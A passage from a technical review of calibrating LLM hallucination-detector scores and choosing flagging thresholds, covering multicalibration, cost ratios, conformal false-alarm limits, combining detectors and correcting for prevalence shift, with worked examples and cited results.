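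Their remedy is histogram binning, which can also reorder groups of answers. Applied to the semantic entropy of GPT-3.5's answers, it lowered the rank-calibration error in all 24 settings they tested, in one case on TriviaQA from 0.209 to 0.047. But a low rank-calibration error, like good calibration, is little evidence that a detector separates hallucinations from correct answers well. For example, a detector is perfectly rank-calibrated if the hallucination rate rises steadily from 49% at its lowest scores to 51% at its highest.

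### Calibration within subgroups

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.7 to 100 answers about law and 100 about history, and 90 of the law answers and 50 of the history answers are hallucinated. The overall rate is 70%, so the score is calibrated, but it misleads anyone who asks about only one of the subjects. Detommaso and colleagues describe the same problem with questions about state capitals and requests for academic citations.

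*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tests 15 methods and finds that a model's answers agree less when a question has several right answers. Even within one subject, a map fitted to a mix of questions could therefore give too high a probability of hallucination for these questions and too low a probability for the rest.

Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list:

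P(Y = 1 | S = p, output in group *g*) = p for every *g*

The groups may overlap, so one output can belong to "law", "long answers" and "questions with dates". Fitting a separate map for each group would then give that output three different probabilities. The standard algorithm instead corrects a single score repeatedly:

1. Round the scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For every combination of group and score, find the gap between the hallucination rate and the score. Square it and multiply it by the combination's share of all outputs.
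3. Take the combination with the largest result and shift its scores by the gap.
4. Round again, and repeat until every group's error is below a tolerance α.

The algorithm stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds. It needs a starting score between 0 and 1, so another map must first convert an entropy to that range. It also needs many labels. With 20 groups that don't overlap and ten score levels, 2,000 labeled outputs give an average of only ten per combination of group and level, so the algorithm may adjust scores to fit noise.

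Detommaso and colleagues modified it to limit this overfitting. Their version corrects all scores above or below a level at once, so each step uses more outputs. It also rescales those scores rather than shifting them. It stops when the error on separate validation data stops falling or when the selected set becomes too small. They formed groups by clustering the questions or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a question concerns mathematics.

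They tested the methods on six question-answering datasets. For MMLU, an exam-style test, they give the squared calibration error within each of 16 subjects. Averaged over the subjects, their figures come to:

| Method | Uses groups | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | no | 0.091 |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | yes | 0.041 |
| Histogram binning | no | 0.032 |
| Linear scaling | no | 0.027 |
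| Multicalibration, modified | yes | 0.023 |

The square root of the error, which gives the typical gap within a subject, falls from about 30 percentage points without calibration to about 15 with the modified algorithm. Linear scaling achieves most of that improvement, although it has only two parameters and uses no information about subjects. The original algorithm does worse than plain binning. The modified version has the lowest error in ten of the 16 subjects, but in the "miscellaneous" category it raises the error from 0.026 to 0.030, although the paper states that every method improves on the uncalibrated scores.

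*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) extends the choice of groups to features of the model's written reasoning. Using Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks, the study compares plain histogram binning with maps fitted using groups based on topic, reasoning or both. It checks every map on the topic groups, regardless of which groups were used to fit it, and reports both the average error and the error for the worst topic. The worst-topic figure is useful because an average over 16 subjects can look good while one subject remains poorly calibrated.

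Multicalibration can change the order of outputs, because two outputs with the same raw score can get different probabilities if they belong to different groups. Part of any gain in AUROC may therefore come from the groups, as it can when datasets are pooled. To compare detectors fairly after multicalibration, an evaluator has to use the same groups for every detector and include a multicalibrated constant score as a baseline.

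### Calibrating and combining several scores

The 2024 study by Valentin and colleagues is an early application of multicalibration to hallucination detection, and the models it used are now old. They used 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, 14,027 claims from FEVER, 10,000 summaries from HaluEval and 8,664 items from BIG-bench. To form groups, they converted each question and answer into numbers that represent their meaning, then clustered them. An item could belong partly to several clusters. They fitted the maps on a random 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

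An ablation, a repeat of the experiment with one step removed, shows how much the calibration contributed. These are Brier scores:

| Score | Dataset | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | TriviaQA | 0.2467 | 0.1819 |
| P(True) | HaluEval | 0.3850 | 0.1980 |
| P(True) | BIG-bench | 0.3631 | 0.2066 |
| P(True) | FEVER | 0.0738 | 0.0729 |
| Asking whether the answer contradicts itself | TriviaQA | 0.6438 | 0.2125 |
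| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | TriviaQA | 0.1503 | 0.1434 |
| Asking whether the claim contradicts its source | FEVER | 0.0578 | 0.0634 |

Calibration improved the question about self-contradiction the most, but the result is hardly better than giving every answer the same probability. On TriviaQA, where 68.88% of the answers are correct, always giving that rate has a Brier score of 0.6888 × 0.3112 = 0.2144, and the calibrated question scores 0.2125. This is one of the three detectors that apparently gave every answer the same label. SelfCheckGPT improved much less because its scores were already close to usable probabilities. The score in the last row started out even better, and calibration made it slightly worse.

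Once several scores are probabilities, it is easy to combine them. Valentin and colleagues fit a logistic regression on their logits:

logit(combined) = *b* + *w*₁ × logit(*s*₁) + *w*₂ × logit(*s*₂) + …

The weights *w* give reliable scores more influence than unreliable ones. On TriviaQA, the combination has a Brier score of 0.1105, compared with 0.1434 for SelfCheckGPT, the best single score. Predicting a constant probability gives 0.2144, so the combination reduces the Brier score by 48% and SelfCheckGPT reduces it by 33%.

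The gains from the combination are smaller on the other datasets, with 0.1911 against 0.1980 on HaluEval and 0.2045 against 0.2066 on BIG-bench. On FEVER, the combination has 0.0544 against 0.0634 for the best calibrated score, but that score had 0.0578 before calibration, so more than half of the apparent gain only offsets the harm from calibration. TriviaQA was the only dataset where some of the scores compared repeated answers. On the other datasets, each score came from a single answer, so the scores probably had less to add to one another.

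Combining scores can also save computation. SelfCheckGPT needed ten extra answers per question to reach 0.1434, while the best combination that used at most five calls to a language model reached 0.1485. According to the paper, both the calibration and the regression used the labels of the calibration data. If they used the same outputs, the regression was fitted to scores that already matched those labels too closely, and it may have given some of them too much weight. The results on held-out outputs are still fair, but cross-fitting the calibration step would have given the regression more realistic inputs.

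### A map fitted on other datasets

Valentin and colleagues took their fitting and test data from the same datasets. In 2024, Chandler and colleagues ran a harder test, fitting Platt scaling only on the three datasets they were not testing on. One of their ensembles, LabelModel, combined nine yes/no prompts. Platt scaling lowered its ECE from 22.8% to 5.3% on the newest XSum summaries.

On XSum, the ECE fell in all 42 combinations of method and number of prompts, to between 0.9% and 8.1%. LabelModel improved so much partly because its ECE was high to begin with. By comparison, a logistic regression on nine prompts started at 6.6% and ended at 3.9%. LabelModel may have been overconfident because it counted agreement between similar prompts as independent evidence, when similar prompts lead to similar mistakes.

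This success is surprising because thresholds chosen on the same datasets failed to transfer to XSum. The reason may be that about half of the summaries are hallucinated in both XSum and HaluEval, so a map fitted mostly on HaluEval would already reflect roughly the right rate. The newest CNN/DM summaries, of which only 10% to 13% contain errors, would have been a much harder test. If the scores within each class were distributed as in the data used to fit the map, only about 12% of the summaries given a 50% probability would actually be hallucinated.

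## Choosing the threshold for use

A calibrated score gives the chance that an answer is hallucinated, but choosing a threshold also requires information that the scores don't contain. The user might supply how bad each error is (missing a hallucination or flagging a correct answer), a limit on how often one of them happens, or the number of answers that people have time to check. A quiz app might show an answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong, while a pharmacy's assistant probably shouldn't. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on medical tests, says that deciding which error matters more is a clinical decision rather than a statistical one.

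### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose an answer is hallucinated with probability *p*, a false alarm costs C_FA, a miss costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. The two options have these expected costs:

- flag the answer: (1 − *p*) × C_FA
- let it pass: *p* × C_miss

Flagging costs no more than passing if (1 − *p*) × C_FA ≤ *p* × C_miss, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

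Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the user doesn't have to put a price on either error. If a miss is as bad as four false alarms, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Applying the rule to the isotonic probabilities for the ten answers gives these total costs, counted in false alarms:

| A miss costs | Threshold | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 false alarms | 0.33 | 3 | 2 |
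| 3 false alarms | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 false alarms | 0.20 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 false alarms | 0.09 | 3 | 6 |

At a threshold of 0.2, A flags the seven answers with a probability of 1/3 or more, which include all four hallucinations and three correct answers. B gives r4 a probability of only 1/7, so it misses r4, which is its only error. B is therefore better if a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better if it is more. These error counts come from the answers used to fit the probabilities, so both detectors would probably do worse on new ones.

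The rule only requires the probabilities to be accurate near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the decision about an answer scored 0.8 is the same whether its actual chance of being hallucinated is 70% or 90%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends finding the threshold empirically for classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities. For a hallucination detector, this means adding up the cost of the errors on validation data at each candidate threshold and choosing the threshold with the lowest total.

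Elkan warns that it is easy to assign costs that contradict each other. His example is a well-known set of loan data whose published costs are 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. These costs should be equal, because the bank is left with the same money after either refusal. The same mistake is possible when flagged answers go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's time costs the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the cost of a correct flag should include it.

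Assume that a review costs 1, an undetected hallucination costs 4, and reviewers recognize every hallucination. Flagging then costs 1 and passing costs 4*p*, so the threshold is 0.25 instead of 0.2. If reviewers recognize only 80% of hallucinations, a review prevents less harm and the threshold rises to 1/(0.8 × 4) = 0.31.

The harm from an error can also differ from one answer to the next. Elkan mentions credit card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. An assistant that answers questions about both drug doses and film dates could use a lower threshold for the doses. This requires no new labels if the probabilities are calibrated for each kind of question.

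Many users will find it hard to say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but they can check which ratios would justify a proposed threshold. If a detector has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 at its threshold, and 5% of 1,000 outputs are hallucinated, it will catch 40 hallucinations and raise 95 false alarms. Using it is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is more than 95/40, or about 2.4, times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging everything would catch the other 10 hallucinations but add 855 false alarms, so it is better than using the detector only if a miss is more than 85.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

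At a prevalence of 40%, the same calculation gives a range from 0.19 to 6.75. A user for whom a miss is as bad as ten false alarms would then do better to flag everything than to use this threshold. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* recommends a similar check for medical tests, because every classification rule implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, and that ratio may be absurd.

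### The costs that common criteria assume

People who choose the threshold with the best accuracy, balanced accuracy or F1 are also choosing a cost ratio, usually without knowing it. With calibrated probabilities, each criterion corresponds to a particular threshold:

| Criterion | Threshold | A miss counts as much as |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1 false alarm |
| Youden's J or balanced accuracy | prevalence π | (1 − π)/π false alarms |
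| F1, with best value F | F/2 | (2 − F)/F false alarms |

Accuracy counts every error equally, so its threshold is 0.5.

Youden's J, the criterion used in DECK, is recall minus the false-alarm rate. In the ten-answer example, catching one more hallucination raises recall by 1/4, and one more false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 1/6. A miss therefore counts as much as 1.5 false alarms, and the threshold is 0.4. The ratio depends only on how many answers of each class the data contains. A miss counts as much as 39 false alarms on the *HalluScan* dataset where 2.5% of outputs are hallucinated, while a false alarm counts as much as 13 misses on the one where 93% are.

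Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects to the index for this reason. He doubts that the implied cost ratio reflects what decision-makers want, and points out that a threshold chosen in one population is optimal for different costs in a population with a different prevalence. Youden's J is still reasonable for comparing detectors when both classes should have equal weight. It makes sense for choosing a threshold for use only if the user's cost ratio happens to match the one implied by the prevalence.

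F1 is highest when the detector flags every output whose probability *p* of being hallucinated is at least half the best achievable F1, as Lipton and colleagues prove. F1 is 2 × hits divided by (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), and this denominator equals the number of flagged outputs plus the number of hallucinated ones. Flagging one more output therefore adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5.

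Detector A's best F1 is 0.75, so its threshold should be half that, 0.375. This threshold flags r1, r2, r3 and r5, the answers with isotonic probabilities of 1/2 and 1. The resulting F1 is 0.75. Detector B's best F1 is 0.857, and a threshold of 0.429 flags r1, r2 and r3, as expected.

With F1, the implied costs depend on the detector. A miss counts as much as 1.67 false alarms for detector A and 1.33 for detector B, although the user's actual costs don't change with the detector. If the best F1 is only 0.2, a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. F1 is also unsuitable for a user who considers false alarms worse than misses, such as a company whose customers mostly ask harmless questions and leave if it withholds too many answers.

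Lipton and colleagues also note that the decision about one answer oddly depends on the others in its batch. An answer with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged if all the others have lower probabilities. In a large batch where the others all have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about half that, 1/3, and the same answer is not flagged.

Maximizing F1 doesn't require calibrated probabilities. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if a score ranks outputs by their true probability of being hallucinated, some threshold on that score achieves the best possible F1. Finding that threshold requires labeled data, and a search for the highest F1 can easily choose a bad threshold when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector assigns scores unrelated to hallucination to 300 outputs, 15 of which are hallucinated. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.095, which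 is about the best this detector can achieve on average on new data. But if the highest-scoring output happens to be hallucinated, flagging only that output gives 0.125, so the search will choose a threshold that flags almost nothing over one that flags everything.

### Limiting the false-alarm rate

A company might not know what a miss costs but be sure that it can't withhold more than 5% of its correct answers. Setting the threshold to flag 5% of the correct validation outputs, as in a matched comparison of detectors, gives slightly too many false alarms if there are few such outputs. Conformal prediction, a family of methods whose error guarantees don't depend on the shape of the score distribution, corrects for this. For a limit α and *n* correct outputs, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a procedure that amounts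 to the following:

1. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. Flag a new output if its score is above the *k*-th score in the list.

The guarantee holds because a new correct output is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 possible places among the sorted scores. Of those places, *n* + 1 − *k* are above the *k*-th score, so the chance of a false alarm is (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), which is never more than α. With 100 correct outputs and a limit of 5%, *k* is 96 and the chance is 5/101, or 4.95%. Using the 95th score instead would give 6/101, or 5.9%.

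With a limit of 5% and fewer than 19 correct outputs, *k* is greater than *n*, so the rule flags nothing. The ten-answer example has six correct answers, so the lowest limit at which the rule can flag anything is 1/7, or about 14%. At that limit, each detector flags any answer that scores above the highest score of a correct answer, which is 1.6 nats for A and 0.95 for B.

The argument assumes that the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that the new output could equally well have been any of the ones used to set the threshold. If the questions or the model change, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many hallucinations the detector will find. Random scores would also meet the 5% limit, but they would flag only 5% of hallucinations. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong either, which also depends on how common hallucinations are.

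The guarantee also holds only on average over the validation sets the company might have drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that an unlucky set can lead to results much worse than the nominal level. The true false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters *n* + 1 − *k* and *k*. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on robot control, uses the same distribution to calculate the chance that the false-alarm rate falls in a given range.

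With 100 correct outputs and a limit of 5%, the distribution is Beta(5, 96). Its middle 95% runs from 1.6% to 9.9%, and the true rate has a 44% chance of being above 5%. With 1,000 correct outputs, the interval narrows to between 3.7% and 6.4%. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) suggests 1,000 examples as a rule of thumb for a limit of 10%, because the error rate then lands between 8% and 12% about 96% of the time.

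A company that wants to be 95% sure of flagging fewer than 5% of correct outputs needs a stricter threshold, one that flags at most 1 of 100 correct outputs in a sample, or at most 38 of 1,000. Even a threshold above every correct output's score gives that assurance only if the sample has at least 59 correct outputs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

Wrong labels can make the threshold too high or too low. If hallucinated outputs are labeled correct, their high scores push the threshold up. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs labeled correct are hallucinated and have the highest scores. If the threshold leaves 50 outputs above it, only 20 of those are correct, so the false-alarm rate is about 2% and the detector misses hallucinations it could have caught. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines why this kind of contamination makes the standard method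 too cautious. Wrongly removing correct outputs with high scores is more dangerous, because it makes the threshold too low and the real false-alarm rate can exceed the limit.

A limit on misses works the same way with the scores of hallucinated outputs. With a limit of 20%, the threshold for the four hallucinated answers is the lowest of their scores.

### Combining several detectors under one limit

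The conformal rule also gives detectors a common scale without estimating the probability of hallucination. A conformal p-value shows how unusual a score would be for a correct output:

p-value = (1 + number of correct validation outputs that score at least as high) / (1 + *n*)

For answer r3, detector A gives 1.4 nats and detector B gives 0.97. One of the six correct answers scores at least 1.4 with A, and none scores at least 0.97 with B, so the p-values are 2/7 and 1/7. Flagging outputs whose p-value is at most α flags the same outputs as the conformal threshold. A p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean a 3% or a 97% chance of hallucination, because the calculation uses no hallucinated outputs.

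If seven detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and the system flags whatever any of them flags, the combined rate could be as high as 35%. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a procedure from statistics that keeps the combined rate under a limit even if the scores are related. With K scores, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags the output if, for any position *j*,

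*j*-th smallest p-value ≤ α / [(1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)] × *j*/K

The constant ε is a safety margin to account for the limited number of validation outputs. The procedure can flag an output because of one extreme score or several moderately suspicious ones. With seven scores, a limit of 10% and no margin, it flags an output if the smallest p-value is at most 0.0055, if the two smallest are both at most 0.011, and so on, up to all seven being at most 0.039.

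Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested it with seven scores calculated from 20 sampled answers per question. These are variants of semantic entropy, the word overlap between answers (lexical similarity), and a spectral score that treats the answers as a network linked by similarity. The main datasets were the question-answering part of HaluEval with 10,000 questions, TriviaQA with 9,960, and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, with 7,983. They used 1,000 correct cases to compute the p-values. These are the shares of hallucinated cases found at a false-alarm rate of 10%, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B:

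| Score | HaluEval | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 36.9 | 37.1 | 69.0 |
| Lexical similarity | 64.3 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| Spectral score | 65.4 | 72.1 | 84.8 |
| Best single score on that dataset | 69.4 | 72.1 | 86.5 |
| Combination | 74.9 | 74.2 | 86.5 |

Across four language models, the combination found between 72% and 90% of hallucinated cases and did at least as well as any single score in all twelve pairs of model and dataset. Its main advantage is that the user doesn't need to know in advance which score will work. Lexical similarity, for example, found no hallucinations on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, although its AUROC there was 0.856. Probably so many correct cases shared its highest value that any threshold low enough to flag that value would have exceeded the limit. On HaluEval, a simple average of the scores came within 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points of the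 new method.

The method does worse when most of the scores are poor. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it found 18% of hallucinated cases with one model and 44% with another, while lexical similarity alone found 33% and 64%. On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, a newer model that writes longer answers, it found 41% and lexical similarity found 58%. Each useless score takes up part of the permitted false alarms, which makes the test stricter for the useful ones.

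The labels also make these tasks easier than they might seem. The method tests whether a question tends to produce hallucinations, rather than whether a particular answer is wrong. A question is labeled correct only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers (16 on HaluEval) overlap enough with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L. The detectors appear to score the same 20 answers. If those answers disagree with one another, they can't all match the reference, so scores that measure disagreement have a built-in advantage.

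The experiments don't really test the false-alarm guarantee either. The published figures compare all methods at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the researchers say in the paper's 2025 preprint that they chose the formula's multiplier empirically to reach that rate. They also acknowledge there that 1,000 cases are too few for a strong theoretical guarantee. Under the paper's formula, even 80% confidence with seven scores and a 10% limit would require an ε of about 4.5, which makes every cut-off 5.5 times as strict. The detector would find fewer hallucinations with those cut-offs, but neither version reports how many.

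The preprint's results were less favorable, too. It combined only four scores, and the combination was the best method in three of eight cases. Some figures for the same individual scores differ considerably between the two versions, so the gain can't be credited to the added scores alone.

### When reviewers can read only so many answers

Sometimes the limit is staff time. If reviewers can read *k* answers a day, the natural rule is to give them the *k* with the highest scores, which requires neither calibration nor labels.

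The rule's effective threshold changes from batch to batch. Reviewers get *k* answers however many hallucinations there are, so they read mostly correct answers when hallucinations are rare and leave many hallucinations unread when they are common. A company that knows its costs can do better by letting reviewers skip any answer whose probability of hallucination is below the cost threshold, even if they have time left.

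If answers must be handled as they arrive, the system can't rank them all first, but it can set a threshold from recent scores. To flag about 30 of 1,000 answers a day, it would use the score that 3% of last week's answers exceeded. Even if the distribution of scores stays the same, the number flagged each day will typically vary by about five.

When the stakes differ between answers, reviewers should start with those for which *p* × C_miss is highest. An answer with a 20% chance of being wrong and a miss cost of 100 should be reviewed before one with a 60% chance and a miss cost of 10. This ordering needs calibrated probabilities because it multiplies them by the costs.

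### Two thresholds with a review between them

A system that can release an answer, withhold it or send it to a person needs two thresholds. Suppose a review costs R, withholding a correct answer costs C_FA, releasing a hallucinated one costs C_miss, and reviewers make no mistakes. For an answer with probability *p*, releasing it costs *p* × C_miss, reviewing it costs R and withholding it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FA. The cheapest choice is to

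- release the answer if *p* is below R / C_miss,
- withhold it if *p* is above 1 − R / C_FA,
- send it to a reviewer otherwise.

With costs of 1 for a review, 4 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.75. Detector A releases three answers, withholds two and sends five for review, for a total cost of 5. Detector B withholds three and sends seven for review, because its score of 1/7 is just above the lower threshold, for a total cost of 7. Without reviewers, the single threshold would be 4/14, or about 0.29, and the total costs would be 12 for A and 10 for B. Adding reviewers gives A the lower total cost because its scores identify three answers that are safe to release without review.

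With these error costs, if a review costs more than 40/14, or about 2.9, the lower threshold rises above the upper one and nothing should go to a reviewer.

### Several rules applied to the same scores

In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to set a threshold on real scores. They recommend that, before choosing a statistical method, an organization identify the risks of its application and decide how many errors of each kind it can accept. They leave open how to measure an organization's tolerance for risk, so their experiments assume confidence levels from 80% to 99%.

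The study used HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 questions with passages, answers and human labels. Removing very short answers and those without a score left 7,703. Three software libraries, UpTrain, DeepEval and RAGAS, scored each answer using GPT-4o-mini. They split the answer into claims, check the claims against the passage and produce a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. A low score here suggests hallucination, so the system flags answers below the threshold.

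These are the thresholds for a target of 90%:

| Rule | UpTrain | DeepEval | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical recall | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Density estimation | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Precision–recall curve | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Empirical recall, the simplest rule, sets the threshold so that the highest-scoring 90% of correct answers pass, which limits the false-alarm rate to 10%. Density estimation fits a smooth curve to the scores of each class and uses the two curves to estimate the chance that an answer with a given score is hallucinated. The other two rules first fit a logistic regression that turns scores into probabilities.

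For RAGAS, the thresholds range from 0.09 to 0.50, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the target. They differ partly because "90%" means different things in different rows. For conformal prediction, it is the share of all answers, correct and hallucinated, whose true label the method includes in its output. Sarmah and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal thresholds aren't directly comparable with those based on recall.

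The paper uses conformal prediction differently from the false-alarm rule above. For each answer, it returns a set of labels that may contain "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or both. A set with both labels always includes the correct one but doesn't classify the answer. At the 90% target, the sets contain 1.62 to 1.71 labels on average. No set is empty, so 62% to 71% of answers get both labels. Sending all of these to reviewers would mean paying them to read about two thirds of the answers. The paper concludes that conformal prediction separates the classes better than the other rules, but much of the method's reliability comes from giving both labels.

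Tied scores also limit users to a few distinct confidence levels, whatever level they request. At 97.5%, the empirical-recall threshold is 0 for all three libraries, so it flags nothing. This happens if more than 2.5% of correct answers score exactly 0, because any higher threshold would flag too many of them. For UpTrain, conformal prediction gives the same threshold at 90%, 95% and 97.5%, and the true label is in the set about 98% of the time at all three levels.

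The simplest method in the study fails completely. It sets bounds 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average score, which assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. For RAGAS, this gives −0.35 and 1.22, both outside the range of possible scores. The formula printed in the paper also divides by the square root of the number of answers, which would give bounds of about 0.43 and 0.45. Those bounds would measure the uncertainty in the average score, which doesn't help separate hallucinations from other answers.

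The recall figures should be compared with caution. For RAGAS, a threshold of 0.15 is reported to pass 91.2% of correct answers and a threshold of 0.50 to pass 93.6%, but a lower threshold can't pass fewer of the same answers. The recall values in the precision–recall rows are all multiples of 1/374, so they probably come from a single test fold with 374 correct answers, while the others are averages over five folds. If so, only about 24% of the 7,703 answers were correct. The thresholds from the two rules that rely on fitted probabilities depend on this share, so a company whose model is usually right shouldn't copy them.

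### How many labeled outputs each rule needs

Two rules that need the same number of labeled examples can have very different labeling costs if one needs correct outputs and the other needs hallucinated ones. When 5% of outputs are hallucinated, a company has to label about 105 outputs to find 100 correct ones, but about 2,000 to find 100 hallucinated ones.

| Rule | Labels it uses | What a given number achieves |
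|---|---|---|
| Costs, with calibrated probabilities | Both classes, near the threshold | 100 outputs near a true rate of 20% give an estimate of roughly 12% to 28% |
| Best F1 or Youden's J | Both classes | 100 hallucinated outputs leave recall at a fixed threshold uncertain by up to 10 points either way |
| False-alarm limit of 5% | Correct outputs | 100 give a true rate of 1.6% to 9.9%, 1,000 give 3.7% to 6.4% |
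| Miss limit of 5% | Hallucinated outputs | The same intervals, but 1,000 hallucinated outputs take about 20,000 labels at 5% prevalence |
| Combination of p-values | Correct outputs | 1,000 in the experiments, more for a strong guarantee |
| Top *k* | None | A few dozen labels are still useful to check the direction of the scores |
| Two thresholds | Both classes, near both thresholds | About twice as many as for a single cost threshold |

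Small errors in the probabilities do little harm under the cost rule, even though its interval looks wide, because flagging and passing have almost the same expected loss near the threshold. Suppose a miss is as bad as four false alarms, and the system passes an answer because it estimates the probability of a hallucination at 0.18 when the true value is 0.28. Measured in false alarms, the expected loss is 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 for passing and 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 for flagging, so the mistake adds 0.4 of a false alarm.

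## Checking that the threshold holds on new data

A threshold remains suitable only while new outputs resemble the validation outputs used to choose it. Hallucinations can become more or less common, the same kind of output can start getting different scores, or the model can begin to hallucinate in a new way.

If only the prevalence changes, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a medical classifier used during an outbreak, whose results should change because the disease has become more common. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists several names for this change, including prior probability shift, target shift and label shift.

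A threshold may not hold on new data if the generator, prompt, answer length or detector version has changed, even when the kind of output is the same. If detector A samples five answers instead of ten and keeps its threshold of 1.4 nats, it flags an output only when all five answers differ in meaning, because the next-highest possible score is 1.33. Numerical precision can also matter. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) lost between 0.02 and 0.16 of AUROC when they accidentally ran a detector at a different precision from the one used to train it.

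A new kind of hallucination is the hardest change to notice. If an updated model has learned an outdated price list and confidently repeats its prices, an entropy score such as detector A's would miss these consistent errors. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses the term concept shift for a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, and notes that it is generally hard to correct.

| Change | What the scores show | What labels show |
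|---|---|---|
| New prevalence | The flag rate moves, the median score usually moves little | Precision changes, recall and the false-alarm rate don't |
| New scores for the same kind of output | The whole distribution may move, including the median | Recall or the false-alarm rate changes |
| New kind of hallucination | Often nothing unusual | More hallucinations among unflagged outputs |

### Correcting for a new prevalence

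If only the prevalence has changed, calibrated probabilities can be corrected without refitting the detector. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an output with score *s* is hallucinated are

odds = π / (1 − π) × f₁(*s*) / f₀(*s*)

where π is the prevalence, and f₁ and f₀ are the distributions of scores among hallucinated and correct outputs. If these distributions stay the same, only the first fraction changes, so

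new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1. If the prevalence falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the odds are multiplied by (0.1/0.9)/(0.4/0.6) = 1/6. The new odds are therefore 1/6, a probability of 0.143. *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) uses Bayes' rule in this way to update a classifier's existing probabilities.

If a user considers a miss as bad as four false alarms, the threshold on the corrected probability is still 0.2, but this now corresponds to 0.6 on the old scale. With detector A's isotonic probabilities, the user would now flag only r1 and r2 instead of seven answers. Those two answers' probabilities of 1 don't change because their odds are infinite, which is another reason to distrust a probability of exactly 0 or 1 based on two answers.

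A limit on the false-alarm rate doesn't need this correction, because it depends only on the scores of correct outputs.

The correction is wrong if prevalence changes for a different reason. Suppose an assistant starts getting harder questions, so more answers have high scores, but the chance of hallucination at any given score stays the same (covariate shift). The old probabilities are still right, and the correction would make them less accurate.

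A few labels can help distinguish the two cases. If the prevalence fell from 0.4 to 0.1, one check is to label 20 randomly chosen outputs with an old probability near 0.5. About three should be hallucinated if the correction is right, and about ten if the old probabilities still hold. A count far from both would suggest that something else has changed.

It also helps to label a random sample of all outputs and compare each class's scores with its validation scores. Of 100 outputs at the new prevalence, about 90 should be correct. If the false-alarm rate was 10% in validation and hasn't changed, between 4 and 15 of those 90 should be flagged, allowing for chance. The ten or so hallucinated outputs are too few to estimate recall usefully.

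The correction also requires an estimate of the new prevalence. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the old probabilities have to be recalibrated before they are averaged over the new outputs to get this estimate. At a threshold of 1.4, 75% of the answers detector A flags are hallucinations, as are 1/6 of the answers it passes. If prevalence falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the detector flags 22.5% of outputs. Averaging the old probabilities then gives 0.225 × 0.75 + 0.775 × 1/6 = 0.30, three times the true prevalence.

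The flag rate gives a better estimate under the same assumption:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.225 − 0.167)/(0.75 − 0.167) = 0.10. The estimate becomes unstable if recall and the false-alarm rate are close together.

### Moving thresholds between domains

An extreme change in prevalence can make an F1 threshold useless. In *HalluScan*, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 in each of three domains and applied it to all three. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over the six detection methods, with the result of flagging everything added for comparison:

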